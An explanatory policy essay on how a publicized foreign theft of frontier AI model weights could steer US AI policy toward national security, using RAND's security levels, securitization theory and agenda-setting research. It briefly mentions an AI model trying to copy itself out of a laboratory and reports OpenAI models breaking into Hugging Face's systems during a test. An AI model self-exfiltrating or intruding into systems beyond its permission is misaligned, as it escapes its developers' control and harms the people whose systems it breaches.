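# How a publicized foreign theft of AI model weights could turn American AI policy toward national security

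## What a weight theft is, and which AI policies are at stake

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google starts with a network whose numbers are meaningless, runs vast amounts of text and other data through it, and adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs become useful. The weights are stored in files, which total terabytes for the largest models, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep these files to themselves and sell access over the internet, so customers can send questions and receive answers while the weights stay in the data centre.

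Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a model's weight files. Members of Congress from both parties worry that a foreign state, above all China, will steal them. This worry bears on an older argument in Washington about the purpose of AI policy. Some policies aim to prevent harm from AI systems, no matter who runs them, while others aim to keep the technology away from rivals and keep American industry ahead. If the public learned that a foreign state had copied one of the most capable American models, the second kind of policy might expand at the expense of the first. But both kinds might also expand, or the theft might only speed up changes that were already coming.

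### Why one copy carries most of the value

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, gives the usual explanation of why weights are worth stealing. A developer needs processing power, training data and the know-how to use both to make the weights. Estimates that RAND cites put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights skips all of that and needs only hardware to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). At that price, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These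 figures are dated, but the gap is so wide that more exact figures would not change the conclusion. A thief would still need a great many chips to serve millions of users, so stealing a working model does not provide a working AI industry.

The copy also escapes the developer's control. A company that sells access can watch for dangerous requests, close accounts and fix faults in one place, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, likens stolen weights to open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, because in both cases users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Theft is worse because closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and because a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure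 that pushes a company toward caution.

It is less clear how far ahead a theft would put the thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage." That looks high for a model already on the market. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year, and Chinese developers make many of the best open ones, so a Chinese thief would probably gain months. An advantage of years is more plausible for a model that a company has kept for its own use. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, where the model earns more by developing its successors than by serving customers. A rival who copied that model could use it to develop the next one.

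### Copied answers and stolen designs

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a rival's model, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs its own chips and engineers, and it gets a model that resembles the rival's without obtaining the rival's weights. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the provider's terms, and American companies accused several Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation in 2026.

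Public discussion conflates distillation with weight theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, both described distillation as "stealing" in July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The technical literature doesn't always separate them either. RAND includes "mimicry" of weights in its subject and lists distillation among 38 ways of attacking them. The distinction is still useful because distillation makes it hard to tell how much was taken. As Transformer pointed out about Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot, outsiders do not know how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. When weights are copied, it is clear what the thief obtained, though the thief's identity may be very uncertain.

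Stolen designs are a third category. A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, whose writers sell secure communications, treats his case as the closest analogy to the present danger. But Ding took more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputing architecture. They could help a company build computing systems for training AI models, and he pitched investors in Beijing on doing so, but they would not let anyone run a Google model.

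Designs are also much harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen. Weights are bulky, and a company can keep them in a few places and monitor what leaves. Because weights are easier to protect, a company that loses them will look more careless, and investigators will have a better chance of establishing that a particular file went missing.

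### RAND's security levels

The scale that people now use to discuss weight security comes from the same 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | One of RAND's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication |
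| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

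In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet attainable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts also disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a determined great power.

RAND offered the levels as an aid to judgement and expressly not as a standard, but companies and engineers have since relied on them more heavily than that. Several developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take once a model shows a given dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that recommends security roughly at SL2 when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends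 SL4, with the caveat that the whole field must adopt that level. This condition shows the limit of a voluntary scale, since a company that pays for strong security alone bears costs that its competitors avoid.

Thiergart and colleagues have gone furthest, with a draft standard for SL5 written together with AI laboratories and government partners. It is designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years of time and up to a billion dollars. They propose a network with no outside connection, containing "weight enclaves" whose outgoing lines are physically too slow to carry the files away, so that even an intruder who has beaten every other defence cannot get the model out. Their requirements for buildings borrow from ICD 705, the American intelligence community's rules for rooms in which people handle secrets. They leave open whether private companies can vet their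 own staff well enough or whether the government must step in, perhaps under new legal authority. They aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so a theft before then would hit companies that had not yet built the defences meant to prevent it.

### What the public knows

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, "arguably two", citing sources about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither was a publicized theft by a foreign state. Reuters wrote in the autumn of 2026 that few cases of stolen weights were known. The report and Reuters may differ on whether leaks count as theft.

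None of this shows that spies have failed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A claim about the effects of a *publicized* theft therefore covers only the thefts that a company or government detects and someone then discloses.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district lies in Silicon Valley, has tried to bring the matter into the open. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences, according to the French version of Alexandra Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna is the senior Democrat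 on the House select committee on China, which gives the request some standing, but a member of the minority cannot easily compel an answer. The companies did not immediately comment to Reuters. By 7 October, neither a public reply nor a newly disclosed theft had come to light.

Khanna wrote that theft by a hostile group that is not a state could endanger humanity as a whole, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a click. The first concern is about what the model might do in anyone's hands, so only the second is specific to China. Besides warning about Chinese theft, Khanna wants binding rules on American companies, and he told Alper that the country could not trust Silicon Valley billionaires to write the rules for its safety.

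In April, Republican senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks had asked similar questions with a different emphasis. They wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals it employed and how many of them had privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They also asked what help from Congress or the government would be useful. The two sets of letters suggest that a theft would interest both parties, though they might favor different remedies.

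### The two groups of policy

Safety regulation means rules on testing, incident reporting, audits and deployment intended to prevent harm from AI systems, whoever runs them. One example is the proposed Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It counts as safety regulation because that danger would exist even if the United States had no foreign rival. Safety legislation in general was still unsettled when the bill was introduced.

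The other group contains three policies. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons. The familiar example is the control on advanced AI chips. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering whether to add companies that distil American models to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Industrial policy is government subsidy, procurement, investment or direction in favour of a chosen industry. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that is competitive at the price buyers want, and listed "Build the American Alternative" as its first recommendation.

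Classification legally restricts information to people the government has cleared. The government could, for example, order that a frontier model's weights be handled as state secrets. RAND's SL5 already specifies equivalent protection, but without legal force. Some senators expect a milder form of such control. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) warned that companies and allies could not plan if Washington might limit American models to government-approved users on unpublished grounds.

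The groups are not always separate. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that Washington considered limiting foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but decided against it after the company added guardrails. In that case, a safety precaution made a security restriction unnecessary, or at least easier to do without.

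Both groups want weight security. Developers wrote it into their safety frameworks because a stolen model loses its safeguards, while legislators ask about it because a stolen model helps China. Thiergart and colleagues note that the defences against a foreign state would also largely work against an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the laboratory. If Congress required every large developer to reach SL4, officials on either side could claim the law as theirs, so it would be a poor sign of a shift from one group to the other. Measures that only one side has reason to want, such as a chip licence or a mandatory test for dangerous behaviour, are better signs.

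### Three questions in one

Suppose the public learns that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a frontier American model. Export controls, classification and industrial policy might grow, safety regulation might shrink, and the theft might be the cause of these changes. People who predict a turn toward national security tend to make all three claims at once, but each needs its own evidence.

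Growth in national security's role in AI policy has to be measured by decisions, such as a new licence requirement, a secrecy order or an appropriation. Hearings and speeches take little commitment, and Congress was already holding hearings and making speeches in 2026 without a confirmed theft. The effect of a theft should be measured against that rising trend rather than against no change.

More national security policy does not necessarily mean less of other AI policy. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their safety bill in the same week that the administration was weighing penalties for distillation, and neither effort visibly stopped the other. A decline in other AI policy could be a repeal, which is easy to see. It could also be a bill that never reaches a vote because the members who cared about it have shifted their attention to China, which is harder to show because it requires arguing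 that the bill would otherwise have passed.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Washington was already considering much of what it might do after a theft. Officials had suggested using the Entity List in response to distillation, and the House Homeland Security Committee wanted to penalize companies that extract American capabilities. If such measures became law a month after a theft, the theft might have been decisive, or it might only have prompted lawmakers to finish something already close to done. The content of the measure helps to distinguish these cases. An order to secure data centres responds directly to a theft, while a subsidy for chip factories is only loosely connected to one. Other events also make cause harder to judge. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar called for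 mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents. A theft in such a year would compete for attention with accidents that strengthen the case for safety regulation.

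## Securitization theory: how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. International relations scholars in Copenhagen began developing the idea in the late 1980s. It is relevant here because a theft of model weights would not by itself determine the US government's response. Officials could describe the same theft as a crime against a company, a failure of that company's precautions, or an attack on the United States, and each description brings in different laws and agencies.

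### The Copenhagen model

Older security research took threats as given and focused on how states should meet them. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver proposed studying how the word "security" is used. He drew on the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, which is an utterance that performs an action instead of describing something, such as making a bet, giving a promise or naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, a representative of the state claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver wanted to know what this label permits, whether or not the development is dangerous.

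He reserved the term "security problem" for problems that can undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions," which is why they take priority over those questions. In *Security*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) built a general framework on this idea. They kept survival as the criterion but applied it in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. The theft of an AI model could be treated as a military threat, because a rival could use the model as a weapon, or as an economic threat, because an industry could lose its lead.

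The theory starts with a securitizing actor, who claims that an issue is a security threat. For Wæver, this is nearly always a member of an elite speaking for an institution. A president, an intelligence chief or the chair of a congressional committee would qualify. An AI company that discovers a theft can supply the facts, but it has no authority to declare an emergency and may not want one.

The actor names a referent object, meaning whatever is under threat, and claims that its survival is at stake. The referent object is usually the nation, though it can also be an economy, a technological lead or humanity. The theory requires an "existential threat", a phrase that Wertman and Kaunert (2023) read loosely as a code name for a danger severe enough to threaten the foundations of the existing order. A literal reading would rule out most thefts, since hardly anyone thinks the United States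 would cease to exist because of stolen model weights. On the looser reading, a claim that the theft would end American military superiority counts, but a claim that it would cost OpenAI a year's revenue doesn't.

An audience must then accept the claim. According to the Copenhagen scholars, acceptance is more likely when the claim follows the familiar plot of a security argument, with a threat, a point of no return and a way out, when the speaker holds a position of authority, and when the threat resembles things that people already associate with danger. Stritzel (2007) sets these three "facilitating conditions" beside the act, the actor and the audience as the core of their theory.

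A theft by a foreign state meets the last condition very well. Wæver argues that the language of security grew out of contests in which one state tries to impose its will on another, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintentional. He also repeats Buzan's observation that military threats stood out because they arrived swiftly and with "a sense of outrage at unfair play." Espionage is also intentional, swift and unfair. An accident with an American model might do more damage, but no enemy would have intended it. If the theory is right, officials will find it easier to securitize a theft than an equally serious accident.

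The last element is the extraordinary measure. Early accounts described a government breaking free of its own rules. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, follows other scholars in tracing this idea to the jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the executive decides both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. She objects that few securitizations today look like that. Studying American AI policy requires a wider definition, in which a measure is extraordinary if the audience would not have accepted it without the claim of threat. Under this definition, even a licensing rule that passed through every normal procedure can count as extraordinary.

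### Moves that succeed and moves that fail

Claiming that an issue is a security threat is only a securitizing move. It becomes a securitization when the audience accepts the claim and so makes extraordinary measures possible. Ro Khanna made most of a securitizing move in his letter of September 2026, where he named China as an adversary and said the American lead was at stake. The letter remains a move until someone with the power to adopt an extraordinary measure does so because of it.

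Attempts to treat an issue as a security threat can fail badly. In Wæver's example, communist governments in Eastern Europe had invoked security for decades to block political change, but in 1989 this stopped working. Members of the ruling elites had lost confidence in their own account of the world, and nobody wanted to step forward and call the country to order. Wæver adds that declaring an emergency always raises the stakes and puts the speaker's authority at risk. A president who called a theft of weights an existential threat, and then could not get a response through Congress, would be worse off than one who had called it a crime. This gives officials a reason to avoid declaring an emergency when they are unsure who committed the theft.

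An issue can also stop being treated as a security threat. Wæver called this desecuritization and generally preferred it to securitization. His model was the détente of the 1970s, when West German politicians tried to turn threats into challenges that governments could handle by ordinary means. A dispute over stolen weights could take the same course if Washington decided to bargain over it.

In some passages, the theory's founders treat an issue as a security matter as soon as an official calls it one, and in others they require a social process to follow. *WMD, WMD, WMD* describes this as a tension between a linguistic event and a process with two stages. The difference affects what to look for after a theft, because a presidential statement would settle the matter in a day if the words were enough, whereas a social process would depend on months of votes, rulings and compliance. The second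 version fits the United States better, since a president can order some measures alone but needs others to provide money, create new crimes and impose most lasting duties on companies.

### What later scholars changed

Much of the later work concerns the audience, which the founders hardly described. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, credits Thierry Balzacq with giving more weight to context. He separates the immediate setting of a claim, such as an interview or a summit, from its wider social and institutional surroundings, and holds that both affect whether the audience accepts it. A claim about a theft that would otherwise lead to sanctions might therefore bring only a quiet protest if trade talks were going well. The review also discusses Mark Salter, who divides audiences into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific ones, each with its own expectations. Voters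 might take an official's word about a theft, while computer scientists would want forensic evidence that the weights left and of who took them.

In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, Roe (2008) uses the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 to distinguish two kinds of support. The public can give moral support by agreeing that an issue is a security matter, while Parliament gives formal support by approving the extraordinary measures. Tony Blair never won over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. Roe concludes that formal support matters more, and he divides securitization into two stages, identification and mobilization.

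In the case of a weight theft, his distinction makes opinion polls less important and legal authority more important. The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List without a vote in Congress, whereas a new subsidy needs an appropriation. Measures that don't need a vote would probably come sooner, but they would be weaker evidence that anyone outside the administration had accepted the claim.

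Didier Bigo and others, often called the Paris School, shifted the focus from speeches to the daily work of security professionals. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, they argue that police officers, border guards and intelligence officers produce security through databases, forms and routine. These professionals also tend to join separate problems into one "security continuum," as European officials did with migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking. Tugba Basaran, who studied airport waiting zones, adds that governments often use quite ordinary laws to create places that seem exceptional.

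This revision changes the prediction the most, because the shift toward national security could happen without an emergency and before a theft. There are already signs of it. The draft SL5 standard borrows from the intelligence community's rules for rooms where classified information is handled, and no official had to declare a crisis first. When Senators Grassley and Banks asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals it employed, they linked the protection of weights to immigration and hiring, which is how a continuum begins. Someone who watched only for dramatic speeches would overestimate how much a later theft caused the shift.

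Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), identified three distinctive features of security claims about computers. Speakers describe damage cascading across a whole society, though this has usually never happened. They connect that damage to people's everyday experience of using computers. They also defer to technical experts, which makes political choices look like technical ones. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this last feature technification, and it would be strong in a weight theft because the public cannot inspect a stolen file or judge what it enables. The company's investigators and the intelligence agencies would have a great deal of control over how serious the theft appeared, and both have an interest in how the public sees it.

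Olaf Corry, writing on climate change in 2012, described a different approach to security called riskification, which treats an issue as a possible harm to manage with lasting rules instead of an enemy to defeat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a version of this distinction. Calling something a threat means describing direct harm from an outside source and asking for exceptional measures such as secrecy, while calling it a risk means describing conditions that could lead to harm and asking for precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, people weigh the issue against other goods and compromise.

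Treating the theft as a threat would lead officials toward punishing the thief and securing the weights. Treating it as a risk would lead them toward permanent security standards, inspections and incident reporting for every large developer, since another thief will eventually come along. Those rules look a lot like safety regulation, so if officials riskified the theft, national security policy and safety regulation could expand together. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that riskification can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves.

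Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization, modelled on the just war tradition, holds that securitization is justified only if there is a real existential threat, a referent object that deserves protection and a response appropriate to the danger. These conditions help in judging the response to a theft. If the stolen model were no better than models anyone could download, the theft would hardly pose an existential threat. The conditions don't help to predict what Congress will do, because an unjustified claim can succeed. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with an example, in which George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction.

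### An observable test for each step

A common objection is that the theory explains events only after they have happened. The founders wrote that a claim must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but *‘Securitization’ revisited* points out that nobody knows how to measure resonance. One scholar proposed treating a change of policy as evidence that the audience had accepted the claim. But policies change by degrees. More seriously, if the new policy is the only evidence of acceptance, acceptance cannot explain the policy. The literature has also concentrated on successful cases, which obscures the claims that failed. A reviewer at E-International Relations concluded that scholars had not managed to formulate a coherent methodology.

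The objection is fair, but it applies to how people have used the theory. Researchers can answer it by deciding in advance what would count as evidence for each step. For a theft of weights, the following signs would be enough.

| Step | Sign that it happened | Sign that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A president, cabinet member, agency head or committee leader makes the claim on the record | Only companies, commentators or unnamed officials make it |
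| Referent object and threat | The speaker names what may not survive and who endangers it | The speaker describes a crime, a breach of contract or a commercial loss |
| Facilitating conditions | The government names the state responsible and publishes some evidence | Officials dispute who did it or keep the answer secret |
| Audience | Legislators, judges or executives who opposed a measure before the theft now support it, uphold it or comply | The same people keep their earlier positions |
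| Extraordinary measure | The government adopts something that it had earlier rejected or that nobody had seriously proposed | The government adopts only what was already close to completion |
| Desecuritization | Officials later suspend the measure or trade it for something else | The measure outlasts the news coverage and the next election |

The audience test matters most, because an observer can record particular people's positions before any theft and check afterward whether they changed. It also separates the audience's acceptance from the adoption of a measure. If a large group of former opponents were persuaded but no measure followed, the theory would have failed in that case. It would also have failed if Congress adopted drastic measures although nobody in authority had argued that anything vital was at stake.

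Continued speeches about the threat would prove little either way, because Sperling and Webber, two scholars of NATO, expect the language of threat to continue after a government has adopted its measures, as Floyd (2018) notes in *Collective securitisation in the EU*. The table would also miss the quiet changes that interest the Paris School, which appear in staff vetting rules, procurement contracts and building standards. It would be useful to compare the rate of such changes before and after the theft.

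### One sentence, two things to protect

Suppose the president announces, "A foreign state has stolen our most capable model." This sentence contains most of the elements of a securitizing move. "A foreign state" identifies an enemy, "stolen" conveys unfairness, and "most capable" indicates how serious the loss is. "Our" turns a company's property into the nation's. The sentence doesn't specify who or what is in danger.

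If the nation is the referent object, the danger is that a rival now has a model that only Americans had, and the remedies aim to restore the American advantage. Washington can withhold the chips that the thief needs to run the model at scale, guard the next model with secrecy and vetting, and help American companies move faster so that the stolen copy soon goes out of date. On this view, the original model needs no new restraint because Americans hold it, and a mandatory safety test that delayed its successor by three months would count as a drawback.

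If humanity is the referent object, the danger is the stolen model itself. Its developer can no longer correct it, and the thief may lose it to someone worse. The urgent task is to stop further copying, which might mean warning the thief about the model's dangerous abilities and urging it to guard the weights. In the longer term, governments would need to limit what any developer may build, including American ones, and test models before they become worth stealing. Faster development increases this danger because each stronger model is another target.

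The only item on both lists is better protection for weights. They conflict on speed, on dealing with the thief, and on whether the American company needs restraint as well as protection.

Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for claims in which a global danger organizes many smaller security claims beneath it. They argued in 2009 that states and civilizations tend to last longer as referent objects than humanity does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that this may be because a nation has a clearly defined other to set itself against. They also cite a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears on why states fail to securitize dangers to humanity. Sears found that great powers may reach consensus when the language of humanity comes first, but that when the language of the nation comes first, rivalry pushes them to put national power ahead of common survival. He regards this as the main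 reason past attempts failed.

A foreign theft would supply the clear adversary that claims about humanity lack. The theory therefore predicts fairly definitely that Washington would frame the threat as one to the nation, even if the scientists who first worried about the model preferred to call it a threat to humanity.

A national motive need not make the outcome worse for everyone else. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a similar case, in which the American government makes companies protect their weights from China. The rule serves a national goal, but it also keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. They compare it to the American biological weapons programme, which the United States ended to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. Ending it reduced the risk of biological attack worldwide. But their example works best before a theft. Afterwards, the rule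 can protect only the next model, and the theft strengthens the argument for building that model quickly.

### American and Chinese talk about AI before any theft

AI policy already contains security language, so a theft would not introduce it. To find out how much there was, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American speech acts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "regulation," and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They then read the passages in context and sorted the texts by whether they used the language of threats, risks or ordinary policy.

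"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" was used 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. In these documents, at least, people writing about an enemy seldom wrote about rules for AI developers at the same time.

Government bodies differed sharply. President Biden's 2023 executive order used mainly the language of risk, and "regulation" made up about 20 percent of its codings, against 1.6 percent for "militarization." In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "regulation" made up 3 percent and "militarization" 11 percent, and China was mentioned 696 times. Part of this contrast is to be expected, since the commission's subject was national security. But it supports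 the authors' view that an institution's mandate affects the language it uses. If so, an intelligence agency announcing a theft would be more likely to speak of an adversary than a civilian standards body.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the party in power explains the difference. Most of the texts about threats came from Donald Trump's first term, and most of those about risks came from Biden's. They called this pattern inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on AI in the federal government did not fit it.

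Scientists and technical organizations mostly described AI as a threat to humanity. The clearest example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An important exception is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. It describes the "free world" as under threat from rivals such as China. Both versions of the president's sentence had advocates in the United States well before 2026.

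The study documents actors, referent objects and threats, but its 25 texts, chosen for their authority, cannot show what audiences such as Congress or the public had accepted. It also names no speech acts after 2024. It does give some idea of which policies were still outside normal politics. The study notes that Biden's order, which made developers of large models report on their training and test results, asked for nothing unusual by the standards of aviation or medicine. A system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. Yet by 2024 a congressional advisory commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, so after a theft only the adoption of such a proposal would be new.

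China is a useful comparison because its leaders have used securitization more to prompt action from companies and officials than to restrain them. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, businesses, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the regime's own security made the government's claim persuasive. Zeng warns that the result could be an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would harm the Chinese AI industry.

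Four years later, Bartley (2025) judged the policy more favourably in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, writing that its initial success suggested that securitization was working. He describes a shift since 2022 toward central coordination, after local governments had pursued economic gain at the expense of national priorities. He also reports that American export bans led Beijing to deepen its control over chips and computing. His assessment is brief and doesn't show that the industry did better than it would have done without the policy. But the Chinese case suggests that the American administration, too, could use a claim of mortal threat not only to justify restrictions on foreigners but also to ask Congress for money and American companies for cooperation, on terms that neither would have accepted for an ordinary industrial programme.

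## When a disclosed theft leads to demands for action, and when it does not

Securitization theory is about how officials win acceptance for a claim of threat. It is less helpful in explaining why Congress acts on one piece of bad news within months and forgets another within weeks. Political scientists usually explain that with three other accounts, which grew out of domestic subjects such as oil spills, transport and nuclear power. These accounts lead to different expectations about a theft of weights.

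### Three accounts of how events change policy

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare and visible harm that affects a particular place or group, becomes known to the public and policymakers at nearly the same time, and raises an issue on the political agenda. This timing leaves officials and industry no chance to prepare their own version first. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, the public and policymakers saw the oiled birds on television at the same time. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade without result, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland expected disasters to have much less effect when no organized group was ready to use them.

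A weight theft would be sudden and rare, but it fits the rest of the definition badly. The company would still have its model, and there would be no damage to film. The company, and probably the FBI, would know about the theft weeks or months before the public did. On Birkland's account, a theft alone should produce a modest reaction. A large reaction would require visible harm, such as an attack on hospitals that investigators traced to the copied model.

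John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on the proposals that already exist. He described three mostly separate streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics of elections and public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period when the politics are favourable and someone can join a problem to a proposal. The proposal is often older than the problem and may have been written for a different one.

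The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* covers three bills that were already before Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act would strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports, the MATCH Act would require allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would put new duties on chip exporters. The institute, which advocates stronger oversight of AI, reported that between 60 and 66 percent of likely voters supported each one. None of the bills would stop anyone from copying model weights, but Kingdon's account predicts that a theft would still help them, since a sponsor could point out that the thief needs chips to run the model for many users. The Frontier Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models, was also ready, so a window could open for either group of policies.

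Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why policy stays the same for years and then changes a great deal at once. In their account, a few institutions control an issue, protected by its favourable public image. When that image changes, rivals can move the issue to another venue, meaning another institution with authority over it. In the 1950s, Americans associated nuclear power with progress, and one agency and one joint committee of Congress controlled it. Once people associated it with danger, the courts, the states and other committees took it up, and the industry never recovered its position.

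After a theft, people might start to see frontier models as national assets rather than products. Authority over them could then move from the commerce and science committees and the state legislatures to the intelligence and armed services committees and the officials who license exports. Those committees and officials would go on to make decisions unrelated to the theft. On this account, a change in which committee holds the hearings would be an important sign even if no bill passed.

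But part of that change in image has already happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that since 2022 an "arms race frame" has taken over discussion of AI governance, and that officials and companies use it to resist domestic regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds the same message in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional testimony. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. A theft would confirm this image, whereas the nuclear industry's image was reversed. The image of AI may therefore have less room to change than the venue.

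### How the disclosure steers the remedy

Where people hear about a theft, and which facts are included or missing, would make some remedies look natural and others irrelevant.

A company that announces its own loss will probably describe a crime by a very capable attacker, which makes the company a victim and suggests government help, such as shared intelligence, staff vetting and a federal role in guarding data centres. An administration that discloses the theft can choose the date, name the state responsible and announce a penalty the same day, and the Entity List is readily available for this. A newspaper with a whistleblower is more likely to find that executives knew and kept quiet. The scandal is then partly about concealment, so mandatory incident reporting, a form of safety regulation, becomes an obvious answer. If the files turn up on a public server abroad, anyone can download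 the model, so export controls on it are nearly useless and attention has to shift to defending against its use.

Sanctions and export penalties also need a culprit. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 participants judged imaginary attacks on the United States. The scenarios varied the suspected country and how certain intelligence sources were, such as 70 percent certain that it was China or 40 percent certain that it was the United Kingdom. Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty fell. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that the covertness of an attack, which includes the timing and certainty of attribution, matters more for escalation than its means or its damage. If investigators attributed a theft to a state a year later, with moderate confidence, the case for punishment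 would weaken much more than the case for security standards, which make sense whoever the thief was.

Who vouches for the attribution may matter too. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* tested endorsements by partisan, intelligence and independent sources, and found that Americans were polarized, particularly over the cyber threat from Russia. They might be less divided over China.

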